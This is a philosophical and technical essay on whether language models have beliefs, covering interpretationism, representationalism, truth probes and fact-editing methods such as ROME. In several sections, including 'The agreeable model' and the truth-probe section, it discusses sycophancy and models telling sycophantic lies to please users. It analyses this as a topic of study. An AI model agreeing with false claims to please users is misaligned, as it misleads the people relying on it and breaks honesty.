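Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that language models may have beliefs, desires and intentions. They begin with the opposing view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model passes on what people have written, as a library or a printing press does, and has no beliefs of its own. Its words have meaning only because people's words do. Similarly, a photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because its author was writing about him, even if the page blew into the copier by accident.

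Lederman and Mahowald think that new sentences do not refute this. A simple program that swaps the names in human sentences might produce "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false and nobody wrote it, but it is meaningful because its words and structure come from human writing. A language model's new sentences could get their meaning in a similar way.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them using that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but the model cannot have copied that connection if nobody in the training text had used the name for him. In their other example, a model draws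 a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. If the model has intentions, there is no puzzle. If it has none, the intention might belong to someone else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training. But base models, which have had no such training, can probably coin names too.
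- The model's builders. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first model's text had meaning.
- The person who wrote the prompt. But a random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and they think the name would still refer to Robespierre.
- The reader. But a frog might evolve to make a sound like "rain" on nights before wet weather, and an English speaker could learn the forecast from it without the croak being an English word.

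This argument depends on our judgements about unusual cases, and someone could reasonably doubt that a name produced from a random prompt refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the reply that coined names do not refer, and they claim only that the cases provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Their argument from prediction bears more directly on knowledge. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances it covers and how easily people can derive predictions from it. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model will probably add that Lu reads French and holds office hours. Anyone can predict this by supposing that the model believes what it was told about Lu and has some general beliefs about professors. A calculation from the weights would also predict it, but no person could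 do that calculation by hand.

The same method works for some errors. If the model says without any evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, an interpreter who attributes that belief to it can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if it gave wildly inconsistent answers to further questions about Lu, the attribution would stop being useful. Lederman and Mahowald say that if its answers were this inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

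### From one answer to a whole mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the bolder conclusion that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. They start from the everyday observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions and goals, and that choosing how to reach a goal takes reasoning.

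Unlike interpretationists, Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence of belief and take no position on what belief consists in, so they are not worried by imaginary machines that behave just like people but have no minds. A man standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand might be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to doubt that he is the killer.

Cappelen and Dever ask how we could ever find out what anyone knows if we accept that Claude answered "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain but deny that it knew, since school exams also rely on inferring knowledge from correct answers. The denial would also leave Claude's continued success in geography unexplained.

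Their starting point is easier to question. They defend it by saying that people detect minds correctly well over 99% of the time, since we hardly ever think that a refrigerator has beliefs or that a person has none. Even ELIZA fooled people only briefly. A company vice-president who did not realise he was typing to a program complained after four of its sentences that the exchange was ridiculous.

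But people and refrigerators are easy cases. Fluent conversation was an excellent sign of a mind when only people could manage it, but a program trained to imitate human writing might manage it without having a mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that we do not seem to rely on familiar bodies, because we readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. This is weak support, because a story's author decides which creatures have minds, and readers cannot be wrong to accept that.

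Millière and Buckner give a more practical reason for caution. A model may answer correctly because the test questions were in its training data, or because it relied on a superficial cue. They recommend testing models on new questions under carefully controlled conditions, and examining the mechanisms that produce the answers. Claude may still know that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but one correct reply is weak evidence that it does.

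### Thermostats and over-attribution

We can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. If successful prediction is enough for belief, the thermostat seems to have beliefs. Dennett replies that the design stance already works perfectly well for such cases, so attributing beliefs to them adds nothing. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point about ELIZA. We can predict its conversation better by treating it as a program that looks up stock replies than by attributing beliefs to it, because we can then also predict its mistakes.

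They do accept that very simple creatures, such as spiders and fish, may have beliefs. Chalmers goes further and says a thermostat plausibly has representations and goals in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. An interpretationist can agree and add that attributing a belief about one temperature to it explains very little.

Making belief depend on what is useful for prediction raises a deeper worry. A being that could track every particle in a person's body would not need the intentional stance to predict people, yet people would still have beliefs. Chalmers gives a reason to think that purely mechanical predictions, even when correct, would not explain why a system acted as it did or show what different systems have in common. For example, two models with quite different weights might both leave almonds out of a recipe after a user mentions a nut allergy. A belief about the allergy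 explains both omissions in the same way, but separate calculations from each model's weights would not show the similarity.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes too much to AI systems. From the intentional stance, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the floor. DeVita thinks words such as "know" and "want" refer to states of living minds and brains, so these descriptions can fit a machine's behaviour and still be wrong about the machine. Chalmers's quasi-beliefs don't imply that a machine has such states, but DeVita finds explanations that use them hollow.

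Interpretationists reject DeVita's assumption about what the words refer to. As Lederman and Mahowald point out, ancient people were right about many of each other's beliefs while being badly wrong about human biology. DeVita would say that AI systems have a "K-state" instead of knowledge. In a K-state, a query draws relevant information from a store and produces a matching output. The new term might prevent some public confusion. But an ordinary search engine also seems to fit this description, so the term would not distinguish looking something up from knowing it.

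### The agreeable model

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. We could explain the reply by saying that the model wants to be truthful but falsely believes that Sydney is the capital, or that it knows the capital is Canberra but wants to please the user.

Davidson discussed a similar case, in which a speaker calls emeralds blue. She may mean what we mean by "blue" and have a false belief about emeralds, or she may mean green and have a true one. Her interpreter can attribute either belief to her by adjusting what he takes her words to mean. With the agreeable model, the interpreter can instead adjust what he takes the model to want.

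Lewis's principles conflict here. Charity favours the belief about Canberra, since the model's training text presumably contained the right answer many times. Truthfulness favours the belief about Sydney. The Manifestation Principle does not settle the conflict, because it makes an exception for speakers who have a reason to deceive, and a wish to please could be such a reason.

A tester could gather more evidence by opening a new conversation and asking for the capital without suggesting an answer. If the model says Canberra, it probably has no standing belief in Sydney. In another conversation, she could claim that the capital is Melbourne and see whether the model agrees with that too. She could also ask it to plan a visit to the Australian parliament, without saying where she thinks it is. Or she could say that she thinks the capital is Sydney but has a quiz tomorrow and would be grateful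 for a correction. A model that knows the answer and wants to please should then say Canberra, while a truthful but mistaken one should still say Sydney.

These tests may also suggest that the model first believed the capital was Canberra, but trusted the user and changed its mind. Testers could check this by varying who is speaking. A model that trusts people for good reasons should give more weight to an Australian geography teacher than to a six-year-old, whereas a model that just wants to agree might go along with both. An interpreter could still maintain that the model wants to please by adding that it is keener to please teachers. But each such addition makes the interpretation more complicated, and eventually it will be worse than a simpler rival.

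Someone with Lewis's evidence could also look inside the model. Researchers found a pattern of activations that occurs when Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, is being sycophantic. But Chalmers warns that this pattern may not be a goal, since one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. If the pattern appeared during the reply about Sydney, it would support the second interpretation without proving it.

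Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that we should look for the scheme that best interprets Karl's whole kind, at different times and in different circumstances. His analogy is a faulty pocket calculator, in which an internal state counts as storing a certain number because it does so in other calculators of the same model, even if it works differently in this one. Likewise, we should interpret an agreeable reply about Sydney using the scheme that works best across many conversations. But it is unclear whether a chatbot's kind is every copy of the same weights, every version of the product or every model playing a helpful assistant. Lewis admits that when the choice of kind is unclear, what Karl believes may be unclear too.

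Dennett thinks that two interpretations can always tie for best, and that no further fact would then make one of them correct. Lewis allows for ties only when no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. If two interpretations satisfied all his principles perfectly and still disagreed about what Karl believes, he would conclude that a principle was missing. He calls this a credo and does not prove it.

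Language models may well produce ties of this imperfect kind. Suppose a model names Canberra unprompted in some conversations and Sydney in others, and corrects some users but not others, with no pattern that anyone can find. The two interpretations might each predict seven replies out of ten and fail on different ones. More testing would measure more precisely how often each fails, but it might never show that one is more accurate than the other.

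Davidson considered indeterminacy harmless and compared it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The comparison fits the emeralds better than this model, because Celsius converts exactly into Fahrenheit, while these two interpretations predict different replies.

### Two lists for one model

Chalmers notes that Lewis suggests a format that could be used for recording a system's attitudes. Each entry would have the form "Karl believes, to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a given sentence expresses in a given context", where Karl is the subject in Lewis's example. The sentence can be in Karl's language or ours. A list for human readers would have to use ours, but Chalmers thinks some of an AI system's propositions might need new notation because no sentence of ours expresses them.

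The compiler also couldn't settle the entries one at a time. If she decides that the speaker in Davidson's example means green by "blue", she will write that the speaker believes emeralds are green. A compiler who takes "blue" to mean blue will write that the speaker believes emeralds are blue. Each must then apply her own reading of "blue" to the speaker's remarks about grass and frogs, so their lists will differ in many places.

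Lewis describes two ways to talk about Karl's beliefs when the best interpretations conflict. We can count only the beliefs on which they all agree, or every belief that any of them gives him. For the model with the tied interpretations, the first method would give it no belief about which city is the capital of Australia. The second would give it both the belief that the capital is Canberra and the belief that it is Sydney. A traveller couldn't use either set of beliefs to predict which city the model will name, because its answer also depends on whether it wants to please him.

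## Does a model know what is represented inside it?

Representationalists would try to settle the case of Canberra and Sydney by looking inside the model for a state that means Canberra is the capital. In their view, to have the belief is to have such a state in the right causal role, even if the model sometimes tells users otherwise. Lewis also allowed evidence from inside a system, but only to help choose the best overall interpretation.

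### Sentences in a belief box

The best-known version of the theory comes from Jerry Fodor, who argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner language with its own words and grammar, distinct from languages like English or French. On this view, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to have an inner sentence with that meaning in what philosophers call the "belief box". Someone who wants a beer has another sentence in the "desire box". The boxes are a metaphor for what the sentences do. Sentences in the belief box serve as premises in reasoning, and they combine with those in the desire box to make the person go to the kitchen.

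One argument for an inner grammar is that anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry, which we would expect if both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. Millière and Buckner describe the dilemma that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn posed for neural networks in 1988. Either a network fails to reproduce this pattern, or it does so only by running a language-like system underneath. Language models have mechanisms that track which thing has which property. In one of them, the network adds matching markers to its activations for a thing and for its property. Philosophers still disagree about whether such mechanisms amount to an inner language.

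Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Against dispositionalism*, define belief as a relation to a structured mental representation. They leave it to psychology to describe that relation by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Mandelbaum concludes that someone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, even while dismissing it as absurd, because their mind has stored the representation and it has started to influence their thinking. On his view, the same person also believes that dogs are not made of paper. By this reasoning, a model could believe both that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that Sydney is.

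### What the strong version assumes

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, attributes four commitments to what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, the kind that Fodor and Mandelbaum defend:

- Presence: normally, someone who believes a proposition has a representation with that content somewhere in their mind.
- Discreteness: the representation is either there or not there, apart from brief or rare exceptions.
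- Kinematics: beliefs and desires cause actions and further beliefs by interacting in virtue of their contents.
- Specificity: on each occasion, the mind activates particular representations and not other, closely related ones.

Schwitzgebel tests these claims on the example of Cynthia, who gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. If her beliefs about the beer can vary in nine ways, such as place, brand and number, and each has ten options, she has a billion closely related beliefs. According to Specificity, there is a fact about exactly which of them her mind retrieved as she stood up. Schwitzgebel thinks this is as implausible as the idea that a single sentence could state the one true cause of the First World War.

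Representationalists can reply that most of Cynthia's beliefs are implicit. Her mind might store only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door and derive the rest when she needs it. Schwitzgebel objects that this gives up Presence for nearly everything she believes. The reply also gives people too many beliefs. Anyone who knows the digit-sum test for divisibility by 3 can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but few people believe this before doing the sum. And if Cynthia has stored any contradiction, she would count as believing every proposition, since every proposition follows from a contradiction.

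Schwitzgebel adds that there is no evidence for a sharp division between stored and derived beliefs, and probably no realistic way to test for one. Psychologists could time Cynthia's answers about beer and about Lucky Lager, but differences in how long it takes to process the words would obscure the result. This objection is weaker for language models, because researchers could alter the state that seems to store the brand and see whether the model's answers about beer change too.

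Representationalists can also drop some of the four commitments. A weaker version of the view requires internal states that represent the world and guide what the system does, but not a separate inner sentence for each belief.

### Information, use and error

Engineers often call any pattern of activations a representation if it varies with something in the input. Philosophers usually require more. Millière and Buckner first require that the state carry information about something, as smoke does about fire. But smoke does not represent fire to the burning house, because nothing in the house uses that information. So the system must also use the state as a guide.

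Finally, a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally trigger it too. If the state stood for whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. The usual solution is to ask what the state is for. If evolution preserved it because it helped frogs catch flies, it represents flies, and a frog that snaps at a bee has misrepresented the bee as a fly. Training can give a state in a neural network its function, as evolution does in the frog.

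Millière and Buckner show how to test for all this with an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Perhaps it does so because it represents the subject as plural. Researchers can check this in three steps:

1. They record the model's activations for many sentences and train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations carry the information.
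2. They erase the information about number from the activations and leave the rest alone. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, it was using that information. Researchers who tried this in 2022 got that result.
3. They find a sentence with a singular subject for which the model chose a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural" there, they shift the activations until it reads "singular". If the verb then becomes singular as well, a wrong representation probably caused the mistake.

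Calling the state wrong still assumes that its function is to track grammatical number. The experiment alone cannot establish this, because the state's function depends on why training produced it.

### The Othello board

The same method works on a model trained on a board game. Othello is played on 64 squares, and players capture a line of opposing pieces by trapping it between two of their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reports that probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

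This does not yet show that the model represents the board, because a clever probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the position itself. To test this, the researchers altered the activations to change the colour of a square. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. The researchers also left out of the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible. The model did equally well on those games, so it had not just memorised games.

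Later research suggests that Othello-GPT works out positions and moves with thousands of separate local rules, some of which conflict, instead of a few general principles. Together, these rules usually produce the right result. The evidence that the model represents the squares still stands, but the finding affects what else we can say it knows. An inventory of the model's knowledge could include the fact that a certain square is black after the tenth move. It is much less clear that it could include the rule for capturing pieces, because the model may have only many partial substitutes for that rule.

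### How a state comes to be about the world

Othello is a closed world of legal and illegal moves. It is harder to see how a model trained to predict text could represent France or cats, because its internal states might have only the function of tracking words.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that post-training can also give a language model's internal states the function of representing the world, just as a state in a frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies. When human raters prefer factually accurate answers, training favours internal states that help the model produce such answers. On this view, a model can represent the world without a camera or a body, and having both would not be enough.

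Goldstein and Levinstein think pretraining may already supply this function, because some grasp of physics helps predict the next word of a physics textbook. If instead only post-training can supply it, a base model represents nothing about France, however well it completes sentences about Paris. Post-training would then turn some of the model's states into representations of France without having to add any facts.

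What a state represents may also depend on the model's surroundings. A photograph of one identical twin is not a photograph of the other, even if it resembles both perfectly, because only one of them stood in front of the camera. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words work similarly. A name refers to the thing people originally gave it to, and later speakers can use it for that thing even if most of their beliefs about it are wrong. Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical. When people there say "water", they are talking about that chemical.

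Suppose engineers on Earth and on Putnam's planet each train a model on their own planet's texts, and the two models happen to end up with identical weights. If Putnam is right, the models represent different liquids, and nobody could discover this by examining the weights. This would seldom cause trouble for anyone listing a real model's beliefs, because they would know roughly what its training text was about. It might cause trouble if two people share a name and the model has merged information about them from its training text, since there may then be no answer to which person its state represents.

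### Representation without belief

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust representations by the standards of every leading theory. They look for states that carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. As evidence of mirrored structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, a text-only model, saw numerical codes for shades of red and could then match codes to shades of blue. In other work, researchers read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Meta's Llama 2.

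In research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same internal features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the network handled the final translation. If a model answers a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, but the shared features encode the right answer both times, a representationalist could say that the model has one true belief and sometimes fails to express it.

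Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs. Nearly every theory requires beliefs to guide action, but small changes to a prompt can make a model behave very differently. A model's goals usually come from the user, and an agent that starts each session afresh has no lasting store of beliefs, although this matters less for agents that keep notes. However, coding agents break a task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. Beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job seem to explain this naturally.

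They suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent, or that a model with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might sometimes lie. They leave the question open but think representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to answer it, because researchers can see much of what happens inside a model.

### Four standards for a belief

A model could represent the position of every city in France without marking any sentence about them as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for an internal tag that separates what the model takes to be true from what it takes to be false. They propose four standards for such a tag: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard more or less fully, so belief need not be all or nothing, although strong representationalism requires it to be.

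Accuracy means that the tag should usually be right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can test this only on settled facts, not on open questions such as whether humans have free will. Among settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Sturgeon and colleagues separated truth from one such property in models they trained to play people from the past. They trained a second probe to distinguish errors accepted in a character's era from other false statements, and it relied on a pattern almost unrelated to the one their truth probe used.

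Coherence requires the tag to be consistent with logic and meaning. A model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and swapping the two halves of an "and" sentence should not change its tag. Researchers can test this even when they do not know whether a sentence is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Coherence is not enough either, since what is true in a novel can be as coherent as what is true in the real world.

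Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the tag work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this on practical grounds. A model might track truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense. But a probe that worked only on subjects where we already knew the answers would be of little help elsewhere.

The use condition requires the model to rely on the tag. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella and not a newspaper. Researchers could push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the pattern for falsehoods. If it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on the tag. This is generally harder to test than grammar because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing, just as a liar and an honest person both need true beliefs but say different things.

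### How truth probes have fared

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that their probes distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the test sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes had learned to detect something like a simple, positive sentence from Wikipedia.

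Most later work uses linear probes. Such a probe takes the list of activations h for a sentence, with the average subtracted, and computes

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, that the researchers fit to labelled examples. These weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the probe's score for "true". Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that one such "truth direction" could work for sentences on different subjects.

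In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer of several small models. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the false statement always ranked higher. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" scored almost 1 on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, they scored about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but did well in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers have not yet computed whether the sentence is true. For sums, and for statements about how many cities in a list are in Germany, probes could separate true statements from false ones only in later layers.

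The failure on negation therefore comes partly from looking in the wrong place, but it may also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports results that fit this idea, comparing Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that use only the wording of a sentence. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the probes were right about 97% of Spanish translations, an unrelated subject, while the wording-only classifiers were right about 49%. But when the training statements all used "larger than" and the test statements used "smaller than", the probe for a model with 13 billion weights was right only 7% of the time, and the one for a 70-billion-weight model 55%.

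*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that changing the style of medical questions left the truth direction largely intact. Negation and switching to a different collection of exam questions still caused failures.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) suggest that models have many truth directions, some specific to one subject and others more general. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others, but did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies. To produce these lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed relevant expertise and gave an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched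 to the user's answer.

Some of these switches, like the agreeable reply about Sydney, may have been real changes in belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) mentions an experiment in which two models conversed and one model's assertion could change what the other represented as true. But Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their datasets combined did well even on the sycophantic answers, so the model's activations did distinguish those answers from honest ones.

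The general direction was the closest thing they found to a uniform tag, but the model may not use it. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one subject made the model more confident of correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. Other kinds of belief probe also fail to show whether the model uses what they detect. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes probes that read a model's changing estimates from its activations, and acknowledges that the probes cannot show whether those estimates influence the model's predictions.

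### From states to a list

A system's beliefs seem easier to list under representationalism than under the other two theories. If each belief is a separate state, the list can have one entry for each, and implicit knowledge can be derived from those entries. This works only if the states can be told apart. If one state carries everything Cynthia believes about the beer in her fridge, whoever makes the list must still decide how many entries to make from it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network stores facts separately.

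Even a working truth probe only shows how the model classifies a sentence while processing it, and someone has to supply that sentence. The probe therefore does not produce such a list and is better suited to an audit.

Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, do not need a sentence to test. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break a model's activations down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Researchers have used this method to find thousands of recognisable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. But Chalmers points out that finding a model's concepts is not the same as finding its beliefs. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A list of features is like the index of a book about Australia, which might have entries for Canberra, Sydney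 and capital cities but would not show which city is the capital.

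## Are facts stored in a network as separate items?

More than thirty years before ChatGPT, philosophers debated whether neural networks store beliefs separately. One of the main examples was a tiny network that had learned sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish.

### Forgetting one thing

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, begin with how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. Henry wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but he has forgotten nothing else. This makes perfect sense to us, and Ramsey and his co-authors conclude that common sense credits beliefs with what they call propositional modularity. This means that beliefs are:

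- functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one while the others stay much the same;
- semantically interpretable, so that each has a content, such as that the keys are in the refrigerator;
- causes of actions and of other beliefs.

The last condition is demanding because it requires that a belief can have an effect on one occasion and none on another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough for that inference. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train or both, so he could hold a relevant belief without using it.

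### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

Ramsey and his co-authors trained a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. Ten of the propositions were true, such as that dogs have fur, and six were false, such as that fish have fleas. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two propositions that were not in its training set, that cats have legs (true) and that cats have scales (false).

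The network has information about dogs' fur, but that information isn't located in any one part of it. Each weight helps encode many propositions, and each answer depends on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues say it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition helped produce a given answer, although we can ask this kind of question about Clouseau's belief about the train.

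They then trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions plus one more, that fish have eggs. The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. In a filing system, adding the proposition would only have added one card to the existing records.

They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They did not say whether human memory does work this way. The argument seems to apply more directly to language models, since they are neural networks.

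The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks, though. Two people who both know that dogs have fur presumably differ in countless connections between their brain cells, but we don't conclude from this that they couldn't forget that one fact and keep the rest. A better test would be to change one fact in a single network and check what else changes.

### Does a belief need a part of its own?

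Some critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network processes that proposition. Ramsey and his co-authors reply that this pattern exists only during processing, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Other critics suggested that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and his co-authors accept that the disposition lasts but deny that it is discrete, because the same weights also produce the patterns for every other proposition.

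They concede that finding a hidden system like a word processor's in a neural network would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor can delete a single sentence even when the parts of that sentence are scattered across the computer's memory.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that a belief could be a single cause in psychology even if its basis is spread across the whole network. Egan compares beliefs to genes. Geneticists treat a particular gene as one thing that causes sickle cell anaemia, and they are not wrong to do so even though the chemical structures that make up the gene may have no distinct role from a biochemist's point of view. Egan also mentions a small network, built by Forster and Saidel, in which one representation can be added or deleted even though its storage is distributed.

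Egan adds that the common-sense notion of belief implies nothing about how the brain stores beliefs. Six-year-olds are good at working out what other people believe, and there is no evidence that they have any view about the mechanism. The common-sense notion does require that a believer's behaviour come from its own internal states, so a robot that Martian scientists steer by remote control would not count as a believer.

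This reply may save the claim that a network has beliefs, but it is less useful for listing them. If a belief is identifiable as a single item only at the level of psychology, someone inspecting the weights will not find it there as a separate item, and has to go back to the system's behaviour to learn what to look for.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In 2022, researchers carried out something close to the better test on language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact, using a method called causal tracing. Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which works on one token's activations at a time. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the method goes as follows:

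1. Give the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record all its activations. It predicts "Paris".
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" at the start. The probability of "Paris" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the activations at one layer and one token to their original values. If "Paris" becomes likely again, those activations carried information that the model needed.

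The importance of a restored state h is the difference it makes to the probability of the right answer:

effect of h = P(Paris, with noise and h restored) − P(Paris, with noise)

Averaged across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts had a much larger effect than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers work like a lookup table. On this account, when the model reaches the end of "Eiffel Tower", they supply what it associates with the tower, and attention later carries this to the position where the model predicts the answer.

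To test this idea, they tried to change a single entry in the table. Their editing method, called ROME, treats one of the feed-forward weight matrices, W, as something that turns a key k into a value v. The key is the pattern that stands for the subject, which they find by averaging the activations for "Eiffel Tower" over fifty short random contexts. They then search for a new value, v*, that makes the model say "Rome", and change the matrix so that the key k* produces it:

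W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the matrix's previous output. This update alters the other entries less than any other change that would produce the new value.

They tested the method by inserting thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After an edit, the model almost always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change.

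The Eiffel Tower edit also had effects beyond the edited sentence. Chalmers reports that the model would advise someone who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The LessWrong forum post *But is it really in Rome?* quotes an edited model that places the tower across from St Peter's Basilica. This looks rather like Henry's case, since one fact has changed and most of the others have stayed the same.

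### Where an edit stops

The resemblance weakens as the questions get harder. Meng and his co-authors acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Chalmers adds that after the Eiffel Tower edit, the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

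Niu, Liu and colleagues tested such failures more systematically in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended seeing a lawyer about a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Across many facts, over 96% of the edits worked on the original wording, but they carried over to the reversed statement only about a quarter of the time and to a version with a synonym about half the time. The newer LLaMA-2 7B did only slightly better.

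Editing one fact in a model also often fails to change other facts that follow from it. Niu and his co-authors cite an example from a 2023 study by Yao and others, in which researchers edited a model to say that Watts Humphrey attended Harvard instead of Trinity College. The model should then have said that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Edits passed tests of this kind about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple rewordings.

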